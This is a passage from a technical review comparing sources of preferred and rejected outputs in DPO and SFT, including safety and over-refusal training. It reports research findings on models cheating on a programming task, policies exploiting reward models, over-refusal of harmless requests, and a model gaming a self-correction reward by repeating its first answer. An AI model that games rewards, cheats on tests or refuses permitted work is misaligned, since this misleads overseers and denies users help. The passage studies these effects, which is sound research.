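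Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the policy helps most when the policy rarely writes good outputs, yet Zephyr and Phi-2, which rarely wrote good outputs, did better with other models' outputs. Differences in the fixed datasets explain much of this apparent contradiction. If a fixed dataset contains only the reference model's usual outputs, the policy can reach much better ones only by sampling repeatedly as it improves. UltraFeedback already contains outputs from stronger models, so a weak policy can learn from them immediately. Sampling one or two batches from the policy is also a much less thorough search than sampling throughout training.

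### Changing only the rejected output

Replacing UltraFeedback's triplets with ones from the policy changes both the preferred and the rejected outputs. Better preferred outputs alone may explain why Llama-3 did better with its own triplets. To isolate the effect of the rejected output, we need experiments that keep the preferred output fixed.

Pan and colleagues provide one. As described earlier, they proved that DPO nearly reduces to SFT if the preferred outputs stay fixed and the policy keeps generating new rejected ones. On AlpacaEval 2, this version of DPO scored 37.6 and further SFT scored 35.8. With Open Assistant's prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. They used the same preferred outputs when the rejected outputs came from other models, so we can compare the results. All these runs started from the same Tülu 3 model and used UltraFeedback's prompts.

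| Rejected outputs | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| The policy's, sampled throughout training | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| The second-best available from other models | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| The worst available from other models | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

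The worst outputs from other models worked better as rejected outputs than the policy's own on every test except AlpacaEval 2, by as much as 4.2 points on TruthfulQA. This is direct evidence that a policy's own outputs don't always make better rejected ones. But it isn't a fair test of the policy's own *mistakes*, because a reward model had picked out the worst of the other models' outputs, while nobody had checked whether the policy's samples were bad.

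In the *3D-Properties* mathematics experiment with Baichuan2-33B, the policy's own rejected outputs had no consistent advantage either. They did better than Qwen's only when the policy had also written the preferred solution.

Pan and colleagues report a more encouraging result from mixing the two sources. In 10% of the triplets from other models, they replaced one output with one from the policy. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, though TruthfulQA fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. Replacing an output in 20% of the triplets did no better. When the preferred outputs were of low quality, mixing in the policy's outputs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only about 2 points.

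### Why selection matters

The theorem implies that DPO is much like SFT when the rejected outputs are random samples from the current policy, because lowering the probability of random samples has no effect on average. Lowering the probability of bad samples does have an effect, which may explain why adding a few of the policy's own mistakes helps so much.

Suppose the policy in the weather example writes two answers and a judge rejects the worse one, where A is the best answer and C is the worst. If training takes a step of size 1 to make the rejected answer less likely, each answer's score changes on average by its probability minus its chance of being rejected.

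| Answer | Chance that a random sample is this answer | Chance that the worse of two is this answer | Average change in score after rejecting the worse of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| B: wrong temperature | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| C: wrong city | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Most of the downward push is on B, the policy's most common mistake. The policy's own samples are useful here because a judge has identified the worse one. This would also explain how a policy can improve a great deal from two of its own samples, as Llama-3 did, even though unselected rejected outputs add almost nothing to SFT.

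The mixing experiment did use a judge, but unexpectedly, the judge picked the best output. The policy, still at its SFT checkpoint, wrote eight outputs for each selected prompt, and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. If this output scored higher than the existing preferred output, it became the new preferred output and the old one became the rejected output. Otherwise, it replaced the old rejected output. However, the paper's discussion describes the experiment as changing only the rejected outputs. If the paper's description of the procedure is the correct one, some of the gain may have come from better preferred outputs.

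When the policy's best attempt became the rejected output, the triplet compared a better output with a near miss. This might teach the policy what its outputs still lack, much as plausible wrong answers helped in Hamdan and Yuret's experiment. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The conflict is also smaller than it appears, because the mixture scored 39.4, only 1.8 points more than the policy's fresh rejected outputs (37.6).

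### Using the model's own outputs without a judge

To avoid the work of judging every output, several methods assume that the policy's own outputs are worse than those in a trusted dataset. The best known is SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which presents a toolkit for this kind of training, describes SPIN as starting from an ordinary SFT dataset. In each round, the reference model writes an output for every input. This is used as the rejected output, and the human-written one as the preferred output. The policy trains on these triplets with the DPO loss, then becomes the reference model for the next round.

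The SPIN paper reports large gains on several benchmarks, but it proves that training converges only when the model's outputs have the same distribution as the human data. SFT has the same target, so the quality of the human data limits how good the model can get. As the model approaches that limit, more of its outputs will be as good as the human ones, and the label "rejected" will become less accurate.

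SPIN must also generate outputs for the whole dataset before each round of training. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) tries to reduce this computation by using teacher forcing on segments of outputs, so the model doesn't have to write each rejected output from scratch.

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, add the model's own outputs to SFT in a different way. They ask the policy to pick out the given output $y$ from all possible outputs $y'$. In one version, the loss is

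$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \tau \log \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}.$$

The first term is the SFT loss. If $\tau$ is 1, the sum is the total probability of all outputs, which is always 1, so the second term is zero and only the SFT loss remains. With a smaller $\tau$, the second term penalises outputs to which the policy gives high probability. For example, at $\tau = 0.5$ each output is weighted by the square of its probability. In the weather example, the wrong temperature then counts 81 times as much as the wrong city, instead of 9. The loss therefore mainly penalises the outputs the policy is most likely to write, including any good answers other than the one in the dataset.

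The sum over all outputs can't be calculated, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from a few outputs that the base model generates before training. For UltraFeedback, they got bad answers by prompting the model to act as "an unhelpful assistant". These answers come from the model, but they aren't necessarily mistakes it would make without that prompt.

Their motivating example is the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The right and wrong answers are identical until the last token, and they argue that SFT on the right answer may leave the wrong one likely. This is true if training stops early, but the two endings compete directly for probability, so SFT on the right one must eventually make the wrong one unlikely. The case for rejected outputs is stronger when one demonstration can't rule out all the possible mistakes.

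In their experiments, the base version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback's preferred outputs. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Rejected outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 61.8 |
| SPIN | The model's own | 57.8 |
| Discriminative fine-tuning | The model's own | 62.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | UltraFeedback's | 63.0 |

Discriminative fine-tuning takes a single stage and needs no preference labels, yet it beat SFT by a point and nearly matched SFT followed by DPO, though DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. SPIN did worse than SFT almost entirely because its score for following instructions fell from 49.7 to 23.1. Guo and colleagues note that previous successes with SPIN started from a model that had already been through SFT. That fits the earlier finding that DPO works poorly on base models.

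*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Pengwei Sun, 2026) keeps the existing triplets and adds a third output for each input. The paper calls this method DPOP, a name also used for the older DPO-Positive. The reference model generates the third output greedily, choosing its most likely token at every step. If the policy gives the rejected output a higher log-probability than the preferred one, the loss adds a penalty on the greedy output. In the best version, the penalty grows with the gap between the two log-probabilities. The idea is that when the policy ranks a triplet wrongly, its own most likely answer is probably also bad.

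That assumption can fail, as in the weather example, where the policy's most likely answer is the correct forecast. The condition for applying the penalty also depends on length. In the original San Francisco triplet, the vague answer starts out more likely than the forecast partly because it is shorter, so the penalty would apply regardless of the greedy output.

Even so, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, another DPO variant had already reached 74.9%. Lowering the probability of the most likely output may also counteract the concentration that Ren and Sutherland saw during DPO, because it spreads probability over the alternatives.

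Sun chose the settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, which probably inflates the results, and tested on no other benchmark. Sun doesn't say where the outputs in the triplets came from, so we can't tell whether the penalty makes up for the absence of the policy's own mistakes from them. Sun also leaves open how to tell which greedy outputs to penalise.

### How fresh must the samples be?

A policy's own outputs go out of date as it trains. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect by varying how often the model that generates the outputs was updated to the policy's latest parameters. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the outputs for the offline version, so the outputs in every triplet came from some version of the same model. They trained separate models on mathematics, where a program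 checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model ranked the outputs.

| When the generating model is updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 steps | not reported | 78.7 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Occasionally updating the generating model gave nearly all the benefit. In mathematics, outputs up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of fresh samples, scored 58.1 and 75.2, no better than DPO. The large gap between offline and online training shows that outputs the model wrote before training were much less useful than recent ones, so "the model's own outputs" is too broad a category. But updating the generating model refreshes both outputs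 in each triplet, and the preferred ones presumably improve along with the policy. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much fresh *rejected* outputs contribute.

Online training can also make better use of a limited number of judgements. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) tested this on a model that predicts protein structures, giving online and offline DPO the same number of scored samples. With 100 samples, the two methods performed almost equally. With 1,000, the average structural similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.71 for online DPO, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. The test used a single protein, and the result may not carry over to text.

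Fresh samples can also make things worse if the judge is unreliable. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns what the reward model overrates, writes more of it, and gets rewarded again. Using an outside reward model can't be the whole problem, because Lanchantin and colleagues used one successfully for user requests. The judge may have been less reliable in Danish, but the comparison doesn't test this.

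The compute needed for sampling depends on how often it happens. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and another 8 to generate outputs, or 16 when they trained on both kinds of task at once. Updating the generating model less often makes it easier to produce many outputs in parallel. Pan and colleagues' mixing method needs much less compute because it samples only once, before DPO begins. Sampling eight outputs for a tenth of about 41,600 prompts means generating and scoring roughly 33,000 outputs, compared with 333,000 for the whole dataset.

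## Do the findings hold for safety and values?

Most of the experiments so far measured how accurate or useful a model's answers were. Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones, and here the source of the outputs seems to matter much more. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They ran SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, then DPO on sets of 10,000 triplets that shared the same prompts but had outputs from different sources.

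With prompts from UltraFeedback, the source of the outputs hardly affected each model's average score on five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, which varied by at most 2 percentage points across the datasets. Scores on some individual tests varied more. One Mistral model scored 50% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU when GPT-4o wrote the preferred outputs, compared with 39% and 43% when it trained only on its own outputs.

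The differences were large with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection. GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 5. The table shows results across the six models.

| Preferred output | Rejected output | Who compared the two | Successful attacks, average | Range |
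|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred answer | The policy's | Nobody | 57% | 31–69% |
| A larger model's | The policy's | Nobody | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | The policy's | Nobody | 54% | 30–66% |
| Pool of six similar-sized models | Same pool | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| The dataset's | The dataset's | People | 26% | 4–41% |
| Pool of eleven models | Same pool | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
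| The policy's | The policy's | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

For all six models, attacks succeeded least often after training on triplets in which the policy wrote both the preferred and rejected outputs. Rejected outputs from the policy didn't help when the preferred ones came from elsewhere. The three worst datasets paired them this way and led to more than twice as many successful attacks as the dataset's original triplets, in which other models wrote both outputs.

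The third column suggests another explanation. In the three worst datasets, nobody checked that the preferred output was safer than the rejected one. These policies had already been through safety SFT, so some of their "rejected" outputs were probably refusals. If the preferred output was more forthcoming, the triplet taught the policy to comply. Every judged dataset did far better than every unjudged one, and the differences among the judged datasets were smaller.

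The policy's lead over the pool of eleven models also depends on how one counts attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues report a second measure, based on whether the answer contains standard refusal phrases. On that measure, the pool did at least as well as the policy for every model, with an average attack rate of 36% against the policy's 54%. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because a model can refuse in other words, but the disagreement between the measures makes it uncertain which source is better.

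### Did the models learn a shortcut?

Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the mixed triplets taught the models to recognise who wrote an output. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the preferred outputs and the policy wrote the rejected ones, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the policy wrote both. They also trained a linear classifier, a very simple model, to distinguish preferred from rejected outputs. It separated GPT-4o's outputs from the policy's almost perfectly, but its scores for preferred and rejected outputs overlapped when the policy wrote both.

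Such a shortcut would use up the training signal, because DPO gives each pair less weight as its margin grows. Once beta times the margin reaches 5, the weight is about one seventy-fifth of its initial value. A policy that reaches this margin by moving towards GPT-4o's style receives almost no further training on what to refuse.

However, the loss could fall quickly because a model learned a real difference between refusing and complying, rather than a shortcut. The persistently high attack rates make that unlikely here, but they don't show what the models learned instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested three possible shortcuts on triplets that contrast the dataset's preferred answers with the policy's own. The attack rate started at 51%. Matching the average lengths of the outputs gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and matching how relevant the answers were to the prompt gave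 53%.

The models may have used some subtler feature of style. But we would also expect these changes to fail if the problem was unchecked labels. We could separate the two explanations by having a judge choose the safer of GPT-4o's output and the policy's for every prompt. The eleven-model pool, which included GPT-4o, comes closest to this test, and its attack rate was much lower.

### When both outputs are refusals

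Triplets can also make a model less safe when the policy wrote both outputs. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two outputs for every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. A judge model labelled each output as a refusal or not. If only one output was a refusal, it became the preferred output. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

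The training was meant only to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both outputs were refusals. The preferred refusals lost probability along with the similar rejected ones, and some of that probability went to harmful answers. This is catastrophic likelihood displacement, which also occurred in the "No" over "Never" experiment.

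Few triplets can have contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, which was the difference that mattered. If 74.4% of Llama's sampled outputs were refusals, and at least 70% of its pairs consisted of two refusals, then at most about 9% of its pairs can have contained one of each.

Data-filtering experiments support this explanation. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of triplets whose outputs were least similar by the length-corrected CHES score, and the models then refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Triplets with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have the lowest scores. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced refusals. Training only on pairs of harmful answers did too, which is less surprising because the preferred output in those pairs was itself harmful.

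SORRY-Bench includes answers that a varied set of models wrote and people labelled. When Razin and colleagues ran DPO on these answers, the preferred outputs became more likely and the models did not become less safe. In this experiment, triplets from other models were safer to train on than unfiltered triplets from the policy.

### Too easy to separate, or too alike?

Wang, Chen and colleagues plotted the attack rate for each model and dataset against how well the linear classifier could separate the outputs. Attack rates were lowest when separation was moderate. They suggest that very easy triplets teach a superficial difference and that very hard ones carry too weak a signal about safety. On that account, Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals would be an extreme case of outputs that are too alike.

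This reading fits both studies, but it conflates two properties. The classifier measures whether some feature predicts the label across a whole dataset, while the CHES score measures how similarly the policy represents the two outputs in one triplet. A dataset can have both problems. If GPT-4o's polite refusals are always preferred to the policy's curt ones, a classifier can easily separate them, yet no triplet contrasts refusing with complying.

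A better rule might be that the two outputs should differ in the behaviour the developer wants to change, and that few other differences should predict the label. Razin and colleagues' filtered triplets meet both conditions, because one model wrote both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt. Their human-labelled triplets probably do too, since each label depended on the answer's content. The rule also explains why the policy's own outputs worked so well in *More is Less*. Those policies did not start from finished chat models, so they probably complied more often. The reward model chose the best and worst of several samples, which made a pair more likely to contain one refusal and one harmful answer. The rule fits the delta learning results too, where training on the gap between two Qwen models improved the policy's general ability but weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

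Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, offer another explanation for why safety training with DPO overfits. They find that a model often comprehends either the preferred or the rejected output better than the other. To compensate, their method adjusts how strongly training raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. They report that this improves safety while keeping general ability competitive.

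### SFT and DPO for reducing harm

The evidence is mixed on whether rejected outputs reduce harm more than good demonstrations do. Rejected outputs would seem especially useful in safety training, where the behaviour to avoid is often clearer than the ideal answer.

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared the methods in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model. For the safety triplets, Cohere's Command R+ and a larger Aya model answered each harmful prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. These triplets made up 15% of the training data, and the rest covered ordinary requests.

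| Training | Reduction in harmful outputs | Win rate against the original model on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred outputs | 56.6% | 67.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | 71% |

Here DPO improved answers to ordinary requests but did not make the model safer. Human raters also judged slightly more outputs harmful after DPO (30.5%) than after SFT alone (25.6%). When DPO was run without this SFT stage, the share of harmful outputs was about 10 percentage points higher than with it, and answers to ordinary requests were also worse, winning only 48% of comparisons.

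DPO did have a clear advantage in one version of the experiment. When the safety data contained only prompts about harms specific to a culture or language, 7.6% of outputs to such prompts were harmful after SFT and DPO, compared with 10.9% after SFT alone. For more general harms, the figures were 8.0% and 11.0%. Adding DPO on other models' triplets can therefore reduce harm more than SFT alone, though it isn't clear why this mixture worked best.

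DPO failed more completely for Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They tried it three times on two generations of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, using triplets from outside sources and from the model itself, and none of the attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the margin on the training curve was perfect, but the model's free answers did not change. This can happen because DPO calculates its loss only on outputs already in the dataset. SFT on safe answers to harmful requests then worked. The 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety score began at 94.1%, above the intervals of all four Portuguese models they compared it with.

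### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Safety training often moves models in this direction and leads to over-refusal, where they refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal with Ren and Sutherland's account of how one update affects other outputs. When SFT makes a refusal more likely for a harmful prompt, it also makes refusals more likely for any prompt that the model represents similarly. Lu, Xu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts, then measured how similarly the models represented different prompts. The models represented harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes very similarly, and SFT hardly changed this. Early in training, one model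 gave refusals a probability of about 10% even for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

Triplets don't automatically solve over-refusal, which happens when a model confuses a harmless input with a harmful one. Each triplet compares two outputs for the same input, so a triplet that prefers a refusal to a harmful answer contains no information about similar-looking harmless inputs. The training data also needs triplets that prefer a helpful answer to a refusal for those harmless inputs.

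Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, included both kinds. Within 30 steps of SFT on refusals alone, all five of their models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts. Adding helpful answers to the SFT data reduced this to between 14% and 23%, while the models still refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. They then ran DPO with 10,000 triplets for harmful prompts and 10,000 for harmless ones. The table covers the four models that allow a direct comparison.

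| Model | Harmless prompts refused, after SFT and after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, after SFT and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5%, 16.3% | 92.3%, 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6%, 17.9% | 92.8%, 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6%, 13.7% | 92.4%, 89.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0%, 31.3% | 92.8%, 96.2% |

DPO mostly changed how readily the models refused. After DPO, three models refused both kinds of prompt less often, while Llama refused both more often, even with triplets that ranked helpful answers above refusals. The gap between the two refusal rates, which shows how well a model tells the prompts apart, widened only for Qwen2.5-7B.

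*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After SFT on reasoning about safety policies, DPO raised the share of safe responses on one set of real user prompts from 86% to 94%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 8% to 19%.

In Hausa, DPO reduced over-refusal but made the writing worse. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, machine-translated triplets from PKU-SafeRLHF, corrected 3,000 by hand and left another 7,000 uncorrected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these and used Gemini to judge the results.

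| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Every version of the model, including the original, which could barely write Hausa, refused all 500 harmful prompts. SFT made the refusals more fluent, but DPO undid almost all of that improvement. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that the DPO loss rewards only the preference for one output over the other. Both outputs in each triplet were in Hausa, so comparing them did little to keep the model's Hausa fluent.

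The 7,000 uncorrected triplets improved SFT but barely changed DPO's results. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that these triplets compared two safe answers of different quality, so they gave little information about when to refuse. This supports the idea that the preferred and rejected outputs can be too alike in the behaviour that matters. The experiment doesn't test whether such triplets make a model less safe, as they did for Razin and colleagues, because a model that struggles to write Hausa may refuse or fail however it is trained.

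Another approach is to teach the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before it learns to refuse. Lu and colleagues added a short first stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two, then ran the same SFT as before. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% instead of 34%, and Llama-3-8B answered 85% instead of 59%. Their safety scores fell by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Adding harmless look-alikes to the SFT data instead raised Qwen's figure only to 53% and left Llama's unchanged. However, a judge preferred the answers of the ordinary SFT models slightly more often than those of the models given the extra stage.

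### Which stage sets a model's values?

Many questions, such as whether a country should accept more immigrants, have no single safe answer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how training changes a model's answers to such questions. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries, and sampled five answers to each at many points during training. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

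SFT changed these stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but training on each dataset also moved the model toward the stance most common in it. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

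Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH with three preference methods, DPO, PPO and SimPO. They conclude that this caused little or no further change. That seems slightly too strong, because some of the shifts with UltraFeedback were sizeable. On climate change, SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and PPO by 20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. DPO's shifts on the three topics reported were at most 13 points.

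They attribute the small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected outputs in most triplets took similar stances and differed mainly in style, length or tone. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Training the Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised its share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15 points, and PPO hardly changed it.

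Another model wrote both answers in each of these triplets, so triplets from other models can strongly change a policy's values when the two answers clearly disagree. Using the same author for both also made it harder for the policy to learn the author's style instead of the stance.

When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO's updates are strongest when the preferred output is already likely, but this doesn't follow from the loss, because every triplet starts with the same weight. A simpler explanation is that DPO multiplies the model's odds after SFT. Suppose a model is four times as likely to support immigration as to oppose it, and the triplets change those odds by a factor of four. Labels favouring support would make the odds 16 to 1, while labels favouring opposition would only make them even.

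A larger test also suggests that SFT has the greater influence. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash models. One set had only initial training and SFT, while the other was the public versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets were very similar in how often they gave unsafe answers, refused harmless requests, chose badly in ethical dilemmas and cheated on a programming task. The paper limits this conclusion to Gemini and says it may change in later versions. The comparison also covers all the later stages together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rejected outputs.

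Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing bad examples from the SFT data often works poorly. This is surprising if SFT sets these properties, because filtering should then be an easy way to improve them. A model can apparently pick up a trait from demonstrations that don't obviously show it, much as models trained on Alpaca to follow instructions also learned to support immigration.

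## What do single-turn examples leave out?

Training on pairs or triplets uses teacher forcing, so the policy never has to continue from text it has just written. Suppose the policy starts a San Francisco forecast with a high of 86°F instead of 68°F. The good forecast in the training data doesn't contain that number, so SFT gives the policy no practice at continuing sensibly after it.

A rejected output might contain the 86°F, but DPO pushes down the probability of both the wrong number and the words after it. The preferred output avoids the mistake, so neither output shows the model what to write after a wrong number. This is true even when the policy wrote the rejected output itself.

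### How one slip becomes many

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a robot or game-playing program learns to copy an expert's actions. A program that steers slightly off the road sees views that never appeared in the expert's driving, so it is more likely to make another mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier bound on these mistakes. If a learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own.

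For example, suppose a policy slips on 1% of steps. About 37% of its 100-step runs will have no slips, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If slips don't affect later steps, a 100-step run contains one wrong step on average. But if every step after the first slip is also wrong, the average is about 37 wrong steps. In that second case, the average is 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step run and 2.0 in a 20-step run, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

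Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the right action. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats the process. The dataset thus comes to include the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to.

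With DAgger, the policy performs worse than the expert by roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the gap grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one.

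### When errors need not multiply

Later theory showed that ordinary imitation can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse imitation with the log loss, the loss used in SFT. They assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only linearly with length, and querying the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions.

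The older analysis starts from an error rate per step and multiplies it by the length of the task. The log loss instead adds up over a whole demonstration, so a low total means the learner rarely departs from the expert anywhere in the run. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks were no harder to imitate once they put the rewards on the same scale. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. They still expect interaction with the expert to help in practice, for reasons that current theory doesn't capture well.

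A small model that learns from a large one probably violates two of the assumptions. The teacher samples its tokens at random, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can return in the worst case when the expert is random. The student may also be unable to represent the teacher exactly. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this second case, maximising likelihood in simple models of binary sequences can produce an error that exceeds the model's lowest achievable error by a factor proportional to the sequence length, even with unlimited data.

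In Jiang and colleagues' example, one parameter has to serve both a common context and a very rare one. A poor prediction in the rare context adds to the loss at every token, so over a long sequence the rare context outweighs the common one. The trained model then fits the rare context and gets the common one wrong. This error doesn't depend on the model continuing from its own mistakes, so the kind of data DAgger collects wouldn't necessarily fix it. Jiang and colleagues also note that researchers still debate how much the mismatch between training text and generated text matters in practice.

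### Training a model to correct itself

The calculation with 37 wrong steps assumes that the policy never recovers, but a language model can notice a mistake and correct it. An obvious way to teach this is SFT on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model answered each problem, was told there might be an error, and tried again. The SFT examples came from the model itself before training.

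| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The original model often changed right answers to wrong ones. SFT on paired answers mostly stopped this, but it didn't make the model much better at correcting wrong answers. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the first attempts in the training data but worse at correcting its own new ones. So even a model's own old mistakes can be a poor guide to the mistakes it makes after training.

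Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. Training on these alone wasn't enough, because a model can get a full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore begins by improving the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

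A coding experiment comes closer to comparing other models' mistakes with the policy's own. After SFT on paired answers, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of PaLM 2's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and close to the 60.6% it reached with SCoRe. When the model revised its own programs, its accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points between attempts before training, but fell by 1.8 after SFT. With SCoRe, it rose by 12.2. The two tests used different programming problems, which may explain part of the difference, but learning to repair another model's errors did not guarantee that the model could correct its own.

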